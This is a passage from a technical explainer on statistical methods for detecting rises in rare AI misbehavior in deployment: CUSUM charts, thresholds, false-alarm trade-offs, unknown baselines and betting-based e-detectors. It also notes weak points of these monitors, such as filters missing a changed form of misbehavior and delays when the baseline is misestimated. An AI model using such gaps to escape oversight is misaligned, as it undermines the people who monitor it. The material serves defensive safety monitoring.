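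The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines the counts from successive days instead. Each day the company multiplies the previous average by, say, 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the new count, so older days lose weight. At the old rate the average stays near 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.75, compared with 2.2 for a single day's count. If the rate doubles, the expected average rises to 6.0 after one day, 6.8 after two and 7.4 after three. An alarm set three standard deviations above 5, at about 7.2, would typically go off around the third day.

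A moving average detects the change about as quickly as the CUSUM, and product teams already know how to read one. But it has no reset, so if a few quiet days bring the average down to 4 before the rate doubles, it has further to climb and the alarm comes later. The CUSUM never falls below zero, however good the preceding weeks were, which limits this delay.

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart is the closest relative of the CUSUM. Both consider every possible change date, but where the CUSUM takes the largest likelihood ratio, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R adds them all up. Wang and Xie trace it to a Bayesian argument in which the change date has a prior distribution that becomes flatter and flatter, until no date is favored over another. It also has a simple rule for updating:

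R_{t+1} = (1 + R_t) × likelihood ratio of turn t+1

In the running example, a failure doubles the quantity in brackets and a clean turn multiplies it by 0.9999. Summing the evidence over possible change dates makes sense when failures are rare, because thousands of neighboring turns usually fit the data almost equally well as the date of the change, and the maximum counts only one of them.

A threshold is also easier to choose for the sum than for the CUSUM, for which the company has to calculate or simulate the average run length. At the old rate, the average likelihood ratio of a turn is 0.0001 × 2 + 0.9999 × (0.9998/0.9999) = 1. The average of R therefore grows by exactly 1 per turn, so at the moment of a false alarm the average of R equals the average number of turns so far. R is at least as large as the threshold at that moment, so the average run length is also at least as large as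 the threshold. Setting the alarm at R = 18.25 million guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms. Each chart is optimal under its own definition of delay, and the two perform similarly in practice.

### Dating the change

After an alarm, engineers can use the chart to estimate when the change happened and so which entry in the change log to suspect. The chart's value is the largest sum of scores over all possible starting dates, and the date that gives this maximum is the most likely change date. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows that this is the point where a running sum without resets was lowest. On the CUSUM, it is the last time the chart was at zero. In the hand-worked run, the estimate is the failure just after the 12,000 clean turns.

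This estimate is rough when failures are rare. It always falls on a failure, because starting the sum at a turn without one would only lower it. Even at the doubled rate, the chart returns to zero half the time after a failure lifts it off zero, and the estimate then moves to a later failure. If the chart was at zero when the rate doubled, the estimate is on average about 33,000 turns late, or two-thirds of a day. If the chart was already above zero, as it is about 69% of the time at the old rate, the estimate can also be too early.

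A range of dates is therefore more useful than a single one. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct such ranges after an alarm from any detection method, which they treat as a black box. When the old and new rates are known, they test every date t up to the alarm. If t is the true date, misbehavior should occur at about the old rate in the turns just before t and at about the new rate in the turns just after. The method computes the largest likelihood ratio against t from either side and keeps t in the range if that ratio is below 2/(α r_t). Here α is 10% for a 90% range, and r_t is the probability that the detector would reach t without an alarm if nothing had changed.

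Early in a chart's life, r_t is close to 1 and the limit is 20, or 3.0 on the logarithmic scale. The range then ends roughly where the chart last climbed past 3.0, because by that point the preceding turns already look like the new rate. It begins where the ordinary running sum was about 3.0 above its lowest point. At the average speeds of the running example, the range begins about two days before the lowest point and ends about a day and a half after it, so it covers around three and a half days. This is enough to tell a change on August 5 from one on August 29, but not a deployment on August 25 from one on August 26.

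The guarantee behind these ranges applies only to alarms that come after a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that no range of past dates can have a guarantee covering every alarm if the detector is sure to raise a false alarm eventually, because after a false alarm the true date is still in the future. In two of their simulations, with the change at observation 500 and a fairly low threshold, the ranges contained the true date in about 90% of the runs where the alarm came after the change, but in only 51% to 55% of all runs, because many alarms were false. An engineer who receives a range of dates therefore still has to check whether anything changed.

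The same simulations included an older method by Wu (2007), which builds its range around the CUSUM's last zero. Wu's ranges were supposed to contain the true date 90% of the time but did so in only 77% to 84% of the true alarms, even though they were slightly wider than the new method's. The data were normally distributed, with shifts of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, so the exact percentages don't apply to rare failures. Still, the shortfall is a reason not to use a simple approximation to attach a confidence level to the last zero.

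These calculations require the company to know the old rate. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, drop this requirement by using only the ranks of the observations. They assume that the order of the observations carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. The company can treat everything before the lower end of the range as old behavior and start looking for affected conversations from that point. Everything after the upper end can count as new behavior, which Saha and Ramdas suggest using to retrain or recalibrate a system.

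Ranking single grades would be nearly useless for a rare behavior, because almost all of them are tied at zero. Ranking the gaps between failures works better. If the failure rate doubles, a gap from after the change has a 2/3 probability of being shorter than one from before it. But only about 28 failures occur on average between a doubling and the CUSUM's alarm, so the range is likely to be wider than one that uses the known rates.

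## How are false alarms weighed against delay?

The CUSUM chart in the running example takes about 2.8 days to catch a doubling and gives one false alarm a year. Before settling on the chart's threshold, a company needs to know how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer, and whether a different chart would offer a better trade-off.

### Lorden's criterion

A comparison of charts needs a single definition of delay, because the same chart reacts faster to some changes than to others, depending on its value when the rate changes. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, chose the worst case. Much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. His criterion admits every alarm rule whose average run length is at least some chosen value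 γ, and prefers the rule with the smallest worst-case delay:

worst-case delay = the maximum, over every change point and every possible record of grades before it, of the average number of turns from the change to the alarm

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls this measure the "worst-worst-case" delay because it takes the maximum twice. It is the delay a company would face if an opponent could watch the chart and time the change for the moment when detection would take longest.

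For CUSUM, the worst moment for the rate to change is when the chart is at zero. Wang and Xie show this by comparing two charts that start at different values and receive the same grades. The chart that starts higher never falls below the other, so it never raises the alarm later. The worst-case delay is therefore the average delay of a chart that is at zero when the rate changes, which is 138,000 turns in the running example.

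Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. For any required average run length, no other rule that meets it has a shorter worst-case delay.

His proof shows that any rule's worst-case delay is at least a weighted average of its delays after changes that occur when a CUSUM on the same data would be at zero. CUSUM attains this lower bound because its delay is longest after changes at those moments, and no rule with the same average run length has a smaller bound. Like the optimality result for Wald's test, the theorem assumes independent turns and exactly known rates. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends the result to a family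 of continuous-time processes that includes the Poisson process, the usual model for rare failures.

Lorden's criterion may seem too pessimistic, since nobody times a bug for when the chart would be slowest to catch it. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* describes it as more natural to minimize the average delay for every change date at once, but Xie and colleagues note that this problem is generally intractable. Moshe Pollak proposed a compromise that takes the worst change date but averages over the grades before it. The pessimism makes little difference in the running example. A chart that has been running for some time at the old rate is often a little above zero, which shortens the average delay by only about 10,000 turns, or five hours.

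*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) describes a modified CUSUM chart that also takes as input the events at which a change could occur. With the same average time between false alarms, this extra information lets it detect the change sooner on average than an ordinary CUSUM chart. A release log could supply such information, but it would not help with unlogged changes.

### Why the usual formula misleads for rare failures

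The best-known formula for the trade-off is a first-order law, which describes the shortest possible delay as false alarms become extremely rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per turn

For one false alarm a year, or one in 18.25 million turns, the logarithm is 16.7. Dividing by 0.0000386 gives a delay of about 433,000 turns, or 8.7 days. The chart takes 2.8 days. This is consistent with the theory, because the law holds only in a limit that the running example is far from.

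Two other formulas are much more accurate here. Let I1 be the information per turn after the doubling, 0.0000386, and let I0 be the average fall in the log-likelihood ratio per turn before it, 0.0000307. For a threshold b:

average run length ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / I0

delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^−b) / I1

Both formulas come from functions of the chart's value S that grow by a constant average amount per turn. At the old rate, the average likelihood ratio of a turn is 1, so e^S stays constant on average, while S falls by an average of I0 per turn. This means e^S − S − 1 grows by an average of I0 per turn. It starts at zero and is about e^b − b − 1 when the alarm goes off, so dividing that value by I0 gives the average number of turns before a false alarm. At the doubled rate, the same argument applies to S − 1 + e^−S, which grows by an average of I1 per turn.

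Resetting the chart at zero hardly affects either calculation, because both functions are flat there and a clean turn lowers S by only 0.0001. The only appreciable error comes from S jumping past the threshold. Polunchenko points out that CUSUM seldom has exact formulas and analysts usually must solve its equations numerically, so rare failures are a convenient special case.

For an average run length of 18.25 million turns, the first formula gives b ≈ 6.34. The second formula then gives a delay of (6.34 − 1 + 0.002) / 0.0000386 ≈ 138,000 turns. The chart's threshold should be set to about 6.1, because the statistic overshoots it by 0.24 on average.

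The first-order law is so far off because it treats every turn as a separate opportunity for a false alarm. When failures are rare, thousands of turns can pass with almost no chance of one. In the more accurate formula, the threshold depends on the average run length multiplied by I0. That product is 560, and its logarithm is 6.3. The remaining 10.4 in the law's 16.7 is the logarithm of 1/I0. This term matters less as false alarms become rarer, but they would have to be about 10^54 turns apart for the law to be accurate within 10%.

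The law's result depends on what the company counts as one observation. The law gives 3.9 days if each observation is a gap between failures, and 3.1 days if each is a day's count of failures.

A company that used the law to set its threshold would detect a rise several days later than necessary. Xie and colleagues give the logarithm of the average run length as a threshold that makes CUSUM asymptotically optimal. In the running example, this threshold is 16.7. The chart would then take about eight days to detect a doubling, and false alarms would be more than 30,000 years apart. Wang and Xie prove that the average run length always exceeds e^b, where b is the threshold. False alarms would therefore be at least as rare as the company intended, but the threshold is much higher than it needs to be.

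Under the better formulas, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 1.2 days to the detection delay. A company that accepts one false alarm a month can catch a doubling in misbehavior in 1.5 days on average. Allowing only one false alarm a decade raises that average to 4.0 days.

The calculation also works in reverse. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixes the required delay first and then tries to minimize the frequency of false alarms. If the company in the example must catch a doubling within two days on average, it has to accept a false alarm about every 80 days. Shortening the average to one day would mean a false alarm about every nine days.

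These frequencies are averages, and the waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. With an average of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in any month is about 8%, and about a quarter of years will have two or more. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* accepts the average run length as a measure of false alarms when observations are independent, but warns that it may not be adequate otherwise. An alternative is to cap the chance of a false alarm in any period of a given length.

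### Graded failures set the speed

The table shows how long a CUSUM takes to catch a doubling from three different starting rates, with 50,000 graded turns a day and one false alarm a year:

| Failures per 100,000 turns | Average delay in graded turns | Average delay in time | Failures found before the alarm | Delay by the first-order law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rising to 2 | 810,000 | 16 days | 16 | 87 days |
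| 10, rising to 20 | 138,000 | 2.8 days | 28 | 8.7 days |
| 100, rising to 200 | 19,700 | 9.5 hours | 39 | 21 hours |

The number of failures needed varies much less than the number of turns, because clean turns carry little information. Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, reach a similar result for a chart that monitors hospitals for failed hip implants. If the failure rate has risen by a factor of e^θ, the evidence on their chart grows on average by θ + e^−θ − 1 for each expected failure. For a doubling, θ is 0.693 and the evidence grows by 0.193 per expected failure. Dividing the information per turn in the running example by the doubled failure rate gives the same number.

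If the number of graded turns is fixed, the model's total traffic has no effect on the delay. A company that serves a million turns a day and one that serves 100 million will detect a doubling equally fast if each grades 50,000 a day. But the larger company's users will see 100 times as many failures before the doubling is detected. At 10 million turns a day, a model failing at the doubled rate produces about 5,500 failures in 2.8 days, half of them due to the change.

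Grading more turns reduces the delay almost in proportion. At 100,000 turns a day, the chart detects the doubling in 1.6 days. The delay falls by slightly less than half because the larger sample creates more opportunities for a false alarm each year, so the threshold has to rise.

The company can also sample from traffic that is more likely to contain failures. Suppose a filter that takes little compute picks out a tenth of all traffic, and that tenth contains 90% of the failures. A random sample from it would have 90 failures per 100,000 turns before the update and 180 if the failure rate doubled. With 50,000 grades a day, the company would detect the change in about ten hours. However, the update might change the form of the misbehavior so that the filter misses it. Grading some unfiltered traffic would guard against this.

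### Twenty behaviors at once

A company will usually monitor more than one behavior. If it runs 20 independent charts, each with one false alarm a year, it will get a false alarm about every 18 days. To return to one a year overall, it must set each chart to average one every 20 years. This raises the threshold in the formulas from 6.3 to 9.3 and the average delay in detecting a doubling from 2.8 to 4.3 days. With 100 behaviors the delay would be 5.1 days, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of charts.

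This calculation assumes that the grader checks every sampled turn for all 20 behaviors. If each behavior had its own sample of 2,500 turns a day, the delay would be about 55 days. A company with a limited grading budget should therefore use one shared sample wherever a grader can reliably check for several behaviors at once.

*Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) extends Lorden's criterion to several streams at once. The extended criterion sets a minimum average time to the first false alarm in any stream and measures the worst delay over every combination of change dates in which at least one stream changes. The paper's rationale for a CUSUM-type rule is that CUSUM is optimal for a single stream, so a similar rule might have similar properties for several.

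Behaviors counted in the same turns are rarely independent. For example, a reply that flatters a user may also endorse a false belief. The expected number of false alarms a year is still the sum of the charts' individual false-alarm rates, but the alarms will tend to cluster.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) provides a way to combine charts that does not require the behaviors to be independent. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic whose average at the time of stopping, if nothing has changed, is at most the average number of observations made by then, whatever the stopping rule. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an example. Like it, every e-detector has an average run length at least as large as its alarm threshold.

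An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the company can average 20 Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, one per behavior, and raise the alarm when the average reaches 18.25 million. If only one behavior becomes more common, its statistic has to reach about 365 million to trigger the alarm, so the delay is roughly the same as with 20 separate thresholds. The alarm comes somewhat sooner if several behaviors become more common together.

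The guarantee also holds for a weighted average with fixed weights, so the company can give the most harmful behavior a larger weight. It can also prioritize that behavior when using separate CUSUM charts. If one behavior receives half of the yearly allowance of one false alarm, its detection delay falls from 4.3 to 3.1 days. The other 19 share the remaining half, and their delay rises only to 4.6 days.

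Strictly limiting the total number of false alarms may be unnecessary if real problems are frequent, because what matters to the people who investigate alarms is the share that are false. Suppose five of the 20 behaviors become more common in a typical year. About 80% of alarms would be false if each chart gave one false alarm a year, compared with about 17% if all the charts together gave one.

### Putting a price on a false alarm

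Lorden's criterion takes the acceptable frequency of false alarms as given. A Bayesian formulation that Albert Shiryaev published in 1963 can help a company to choose it. The company first assigns a probability to each possible change date, usually by assuming that the change has the same small chance ρ of occurring at every turn. It then chooses the alarm rule with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = F × (probability of a false alarm) + D × (average delay)

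F is the loss from a false alarm and D the loss from each day's delay. Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* summarizes Shiryaev's result that the best rule is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has occurred exceeds a fixed level.

The company can update this probability, p, after every turn. It first adds the chance that the change has just occurred, which gives q = p + (1 − p)ρ. It then multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by the likelihood ratio of the turn.

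The right level depends on the prices. When changes are rare, a simple calculation with the CUSUM formulas gives a good approximation. Suppose the rate doubles m times a year. Raising the threshold by a small amount x reduces the number of false alarms by a fraction of about x and adds x/1.93 days to each delay, since the chart rises by an average of 1.93 a day. The yearly cost is lowest when these two effects balance:

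best number of false alarms a year ≈ (m / 1.93) × (D / F)

If a false alarm does as much harm as one day's delay, and there are two real doublings of misbehavior a year, then one false alarm a year is about right. About two-thirds of alarms would then be real. In Shiryaev's terms, the company should act when the probability of a change reaches about 67%.

If the company misjudges F/D by a factor of two, its total loss from false alarms and delay rises by only about 5%. A rough estimate of F/D is therefore good enough, which helps because nobody can precisely measure the harm from a day of sycophantic replies.

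### A ladder of responses

A company also doesn't have to choose a single response. Grading more turns costs little if the alarm is false, halting a staged rollout costs more, and rolling back a release that users already depend on may cost a great deal. Each response should have its own threshold. The table uses illustrative prices and again assumes two real doublings a year:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm, in days of delay | False alarms a year | Probability of a doubling at which to act | Average delay |
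|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade more turns | 0.1 | 10 | 17% | 1.6 days |
| Halt the rollout | 1 | 1 | 67% | 2.8 days |
| Roll back | 10 | 0.1 | 95% | 4.0 days |

The last column assumes that the company continues to grade 50,000 turns a day. After the first alarm, the chart takes about 117,000 more turns on average to reach the rollback threshold. If the company increased its grading to 500,000 turns a day at that point, this would take under six hours instead of 2.3 days, and the rollback would come after about 1.9 days instead of 4.0.

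The extra grading adds little to the total because it rarely lasts long. When the first alarm is false, the chart returns to zero after about 134,000 turns on average, which take little more than six hours at the higher speed. Ten such episodes would add only about 7% to the year's grading. The extra turns must be new, such as ungraded turns from recent conversations, because grading the same turns again would not provide independent evidence.

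Knowing how often changes occur hardly speeds up detection by itself. Xie and colleagues give a formula for the Bayesian delay in which this knowledge acts like adding about 0.3% to the information per turn, if the failure rate doubles twice a year. The knowledge is more useful just after a release. If a release has a 10% chance of doubling the failure rate, the odds of a change start at 1 to 9 instead of near zero. This corresponds to starting the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at about 1 million, which gives a basis for choosing the size of a head start.

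After a rollback, the company also needs to know whether the failure rate has returned to normal. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) applies Lorden's criterion both to how long a chart takes to signal that a process has gone wrong and to how long it takes to signal that the process has recovered.

### When one case is enough

For some behaviors, the company should respond to the first confirmed case. If a model gives someone usable help with a chemical weapon, engineers need to find out why, whether or not such replies have become more frequent. Ignoring a real case would be so much worse than investigating unnecessarily that the company has no reason to wait for a second one.

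A chart would be no faster than a rule that treats every case as an alarm, because neither can raise an alarm before the first case appears in the sample. Suppose the behavior normally appears once in a billion turns. A company that grades 18.25 million turns a year would find a case about once in 55 years, so the rule would produce almost no false alarms. If an update raises the rate to one in a million, a case becomes 1,000 times as likely.

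The average wait for the first case is a million graded turns, or 20 days at 50,000 a day. If the model serves 10 million turns a day, users will have received about 200 such replies by then. Checking more of the traffic would shorten this wait, for example by running a cheap classifier on every turn and sending what it flags to a better grader. Random samples alone provide weak reassurance about such behaviors. Finding no cases in a full year, or 18.25 million graded turns, is still compatible with a rate of one in 6 million, which would mean one or two cases a day across all traffic.

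## What if the old rate or the size of the rise is unknown?

A CUSUM chart needs two numbers in advance, the baseline rate p0 and the target rate p1, and a company rarely knows either exactly. If p1 is wrong, the chart detects a rise more slowly, but false alarms are still as rare as intended, because their frequency depends only on how the chart behaves at the old rate. If p0 is wrong, the frequency of false alarms changes too.

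### A rise of 30%, or tenfold

A chart tuned to detect a doubling from 10 failures per 100,000 turns tends to rise only if the new rate is above 14.4. If an update raises the rate to 13, the chart still tends to fall, and it triggers an alarm only when enough failures happen close together by chance. This takes about 25 days on average. If the rate rises tenfold, ten or eleven failures are enough to trigger the alarm, which happens within about five hours.

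The table shows the average delay for charts tuned to different rises, each with one false alarm a year and 50,000 graded turns a day:

| Chart tuned to | Rate rises by 30% | Rate doubles | Rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise of 30% | 16 days | 3.6 days | 9 hours |
| A doubling | 25 days | 2.8 days | 5 hours |
| A tenfold rise | 97 days | 12 days | 3 hours |
| All three charts together | at most 21 days | at most 3.3 days | at most 3.3 hours |

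It is safer to underestimate the rise than to overestimate it. The chart tuned to a 30% rise is only six hours slower to detect a tenfold rise, while the chart tuned to a tenfold rise takes more than three months to detect a rate of 13. The company may be able to forecast the new rate from tests before a release, but it can also run several charts at once. In the last row, each of the three charts has one false alarm every three years, so together they have at most one a year. The combination is half a day slower than the best single chart for a doubling and five days slower than the best one for a 30% rise.

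### The best-fitting rate, or an average over rates

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) lets the data choose p1. For every possible change date, the company finds the rate that best fits the grades since then and compares its likelihood with that of the old rate. If there were x failures in n turns, the best-fitting rate is x/n. For rare failures, the log-likelihood ratio is then approximately:

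x × ln(x / (n × p0)) − (x − n × p0)

It is set to zero if x is no larger than the expected number, n × p0. The GLR statistic is the largest of these values over all change dates.

Suppose the grader finds 65 failures in ten days instead of the expected 50. The formula gives 65 × ln(1.3) − 15 = 2.1, which is modest evidence of a rise. On a chart tuned to a doubling, the scores for the same ten days add up to −4.9.

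Shin and colleagues object that the GLR is impractical to run on live data because its memory and computing time grow with every observation. This matters much less when failures are rare, because the best change date always falls on a failure. The company therefore has to consider only about five new dates a day, or about 1,800 a year.

A more serious problem for rare failures is that the best-fitting rate can be far too high. Taken by itself, a single failure best fits a rate of 100%, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of ln(10,000) = 9.2. That would exceed the threshold of 6.1 on an ordinary CUSUM chart, so the company has to cap the rates it considers. With a cap at ten times the baseline, one failure adds at most ln(10) = 2.3.

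A mixture averages the likelihood ratios for several possible rates, using weights chosen in advance. Like the average over several behaviors, it keeps the run-length guarantee of the Shiryaev–Roberts chart. Shin and colleagues warn that taking the largest ratio instead generally loses this guarantee, because the largest of several ratios averages more than 1 at the old rate.

A mixture of three equally weighted rates averages their ratios, so the result is at least a third of the ratio for the correct rate. On the logarithmic scale, the mixture therefore lowers the statistic by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. At the doubled rate, the statistic grows by this amount in about 14 hours. Shin and colleagues used 69 candidates in an example with basketball results, where a team's chance of winning could rise to anything between 51% and 90%.

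### The maximized SPRT in drug and vaccine safety

Medical researchers face the same problem after a vaccine comes into use, because they don't know how much it might raise the risk of a side effect. The maximized SPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, applies the likelihood-ratio formula above to a known starting date. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how analysts use it. At each look, they estimate the size of the effect from all the data so far, compute the log-likelihood ratio against no effect, and set it to zero if the estimate shows no increase. They declare a signal when the ratio exceeds a critical value, which they calculate beforehand from the acceptable false-alarm probability, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

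The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, introduced this kind of rapid monitoring in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. An early study, *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, used the maximized SPRT on weekly data from eight health plans to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. A single early event can trigger such a test, so vaccine monitors have sometimes required at least two or three events before signaling a rise.

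*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* summarizes a study in which Brown and colleagues tried the method on drugs with known risks, using six years of data from about eight million insured people. The test found the known risk for four of five drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. It gave no signal for two antihistamines used as negative controls. Two controls are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the researchers knew which risks to look for. Still, the result shows that the test can detect real harm when its size isn't specified in advance.

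A company could use the maximized SPRT to check a release whose date it knows, provided it fixed the length of the monitoring period in advance and did not change earlier grades. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the second condition the "anchoring assumption" and notes that most of these methods rely on it. Regrading old turns with a better grader halfway through would violate it.

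The method also depends on the baseline. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* compared each month's number of events after vaccination with background rates that the researchers had to estimate first.

### A baseline from 500,000 turns

Suppose the company estimates p0 by grading 500,000 turns over ten days before the release. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, it should expect 50 failures. The standard deviation of this count is √50, or about 7, so the estimate has a standard error of about 14% of the true rate.

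The next table shows what happens if the company treats its estimate of the old rate as exact, tunes the chart to detect a doubling of that estimate, and sets the threshold for one false alarm a year. In every case, the true rate is 10 per 100,000 before a change and 20 per 100,000 after it.

| Failures in the baseline sample | Estimated baseline per 100,000 | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a true doubling |
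|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7.2 | 18 days | 1.7 days |
| 43 | 8.6 | 73 days | 2.1 days |
| 50 | 10 | 1 year | 2.8 days |
| 57 | 11.4 | 5 years | 3.9 days |
| 64 | 12.8 | 24 years | 6.1 days |

An estimate of the old rate that is one standard error too low makes false alarms five times as frequent. The team would then investigate a false alarm every two or three months. About one baseline sample in six gives an estimate at least that low. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the chart detects rises more slowly, and nobody is likely to notice until a real rise takes too long to detect.

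A larger sample reduces the error slowly. To bring the standard error down to 5%, the company needs 400 failures, which take 80 days to collect. The frequency of false alarms would then typically be within a factor of two of the intended one. But few companies leave a model and its prompts unchanged for 80 days, so the older part of the sample may no longer represent normal behavior.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink had trouble with old data when it first tested the SPRT, using an older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. This vaccine was known to cause more seizures than the newer acellular version, but the analysis suggested that it was safer, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. The researchers then found that recorded seizure rates had changed greatly over time, most likely because data collection had improved. More data of this kind would not have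 corrected the comparison.

### A test that does not need the baseline

Ross and colleagues avoid estimating p0 separately. They divide the grades so far into an earlier and a later part and use Fisher's exact test to check whether disproportionately many failures fall in the later part. If the rate hasn't changed, every way of distributing the failures among the turns is equally likely. The number in the earlier part then follows a hypergeometric distribution, which doesn't depend on the rate.

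Suppose the company finds 50 failures in 500,000 turns before the release and 29 in the 150,000 turns after it. If the failure rate has not changed, the chance that 29 or more of the 79 failures fall after the release is about 0.4%. If the company knew that the old rate was exactly 10 per 100,000, the chance of seeing 29 or more failures after the release would be about 0.09%, so the same count is weaker evidence of a rise when the old rate is uncertain.

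When the change date is unknown, Ross and colleagues repeat the test at every possible dividing point, smooth the results slightly, and compare the largest result with a threshold. They set the thresholds by simulating a million streams. A company could store the earlier grades as totals instead of keeping the chart's whole history.

In their main simulations, the average run length was 500 observations. The rate rose from 10% to 20%, and the average delays, in observations, were:

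| | Change after 300 observations | Change after 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that knows both rates | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| Fisher's exact test at every date | 55.6 | 163.2 |

When the rise came after 300 observations, which included about 30 failures, the method took only 27% longer than the CUSUM to detect it. When the rise came after 50 observations, the method took nearly four times as long as the CUSUM, because about five failures were too few to establish the normal failure rate. In the running example, the company collects 30 failures in six days and five in one day. A monitor that starts when a product launches will therefore be slow to detect a problem that begins the next day.

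Ross and colleagues also tested a CUSUM designed for the wrong rates, a rise from 20% to 30%. It took an average of 497 observations to detect the rise from 10% to 20%. They call this a small error, but the assumed baseline was twice the true one, so the comparison exaggerates the extra delay a company with a 14% standard error would face.

Their thresholds also become too conservative when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, the lowest they tried, the average run length was 971 instead of the intended 500. The rate in the running example is 100 times lower, so a company would have to use simulations to set its own thresholds.

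### Betting against the old rate

Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and suspects that the misbehavior rate has risen above its old level of 10 per 100,000. Before each graded turn, the gambler bets a small part of the money on a failure at odds of 9,999 to 1, which would be fair if the old rate still held.

The gambler bets on a doubling of the failure rate by staking about 0.01% of the current wealth on each turn. A failure doubles the wealth, and a clean turn multiplies it by 0.9999. These factors are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, so the gambler's wealth is the likelihood ratio for all the grades so far. After three days with 11, 9 and 9 failures, an initial $1 has grown to about $164.

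If the old rate still holds, the gambler cannot expect to make money, however they choose the stakes or when to stop. It follows that the chance of their wealth ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. For example, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. If the chance of this were more than 1%, their average wealth at stopping would be more than one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game.

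An e-process generalizes this wealth. It is a nonnegative running quantity whose average, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop. The gambler can use past turns to choose the next bet, for example by estimating the new rate from them, as long as the bet is placed before the next grade arrives.

It also lets the company be less specific about the old rate. In Shin and colleagues' version for grades of 0 and 1, the rate before the change can vary from turn to turn and depend on earlier turns, as long as the probability of a failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds p0. If the probability is below p0 on some turns, the gambler loses money faster.

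A company with an uncertain baseline can set p0 at the top of the plausible range, which protects it if its baseline estimate is too low. With 50 failures in the baseline sample, p0 might be 12.8 per 100,000, two standard errors above the estimate. If the company keeps the target at 20, a CUSUM with one false alarm a year at the higher baseline takes about 5.4 days to detect the rise, instead of 2.8.

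Some real traffic still violates the condition. If one failure makes another more likely in the same conversation, the probability of a failure can briefly be far above p0, and the guarantee no longer holds. Grading only one turn per conversation would also help with this.

### One more dollar for every turn

A gambler who starts long before the change loses most of the first dollar while the model behaves normally. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every turn, each with a fresh dollar. Their e-detector is the total wealth of all these bets. When p0 and p1 are known, this total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Because the company adds one dollar per turn and every bet is fair at the old rate, raising an alarm when the total reaches 18.25 million dollars gives an average run length of at least a year.

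The guarantee needs no simulation, but it makes the chart slightly slower. Starting from zero, the chart takes about 158,000 turns (3.2 days) on average to detect a doubling, compared with 2.8 days for a correctly tuned CUSUM. Averaging over three possible new rates adds at most 14 hours. In total, detection takes less than a day longer, and the company no longer has to know the size of the rise or calculate a threshold.

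Shin and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with much more frequent events, where the rate rose from 50% to 60% and the average run length was 500. A CUSUM given both rates had a worst average delay of 91.3 observations. The GLR was given only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, and its worst average delay was 123.7, the longest of the methods tested. The e-detector was given the same information as the GLR, and its delay was between the other two. It was therefore at most about 35% slower than the CUSUM, and it was sometimes faster for late changes.

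Adding up the wealth works better than taking the largest single bet if both use the same alarm threshold. Shin and colleagues applied both methods to the point differences in basketball games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, who improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. The sum raised its alarm in March 2015 and the maximum in February 2016. A company that can simulate normal traffic can avoid this delay by giving the maximum a lower threshold.

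The gambler could also divide a single dollar among all possible starting dates instead of adding a new dollar every turn. This gives a much stricter guarantee because it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. But later dates get smaller and smaller shares, so the detection delay grows without limit the longer the model runs before it changes.

### When nobody has defined the behavior

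All of these methods count a behavior that someone has already defined. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from the text itself what has changed. At each step, a program estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it. The program then bets that the next observation will look like the later group. The return on the bet is the classifier's score for the new observation minus its average score on a calibration set, which is a fixed sample from before the change.

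The classifier can work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image, or with answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes. To write the questions, the language model first describes each observation in a few keyphrases. The program groups these into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model then turns those topics into questions and answers them for every past observation.

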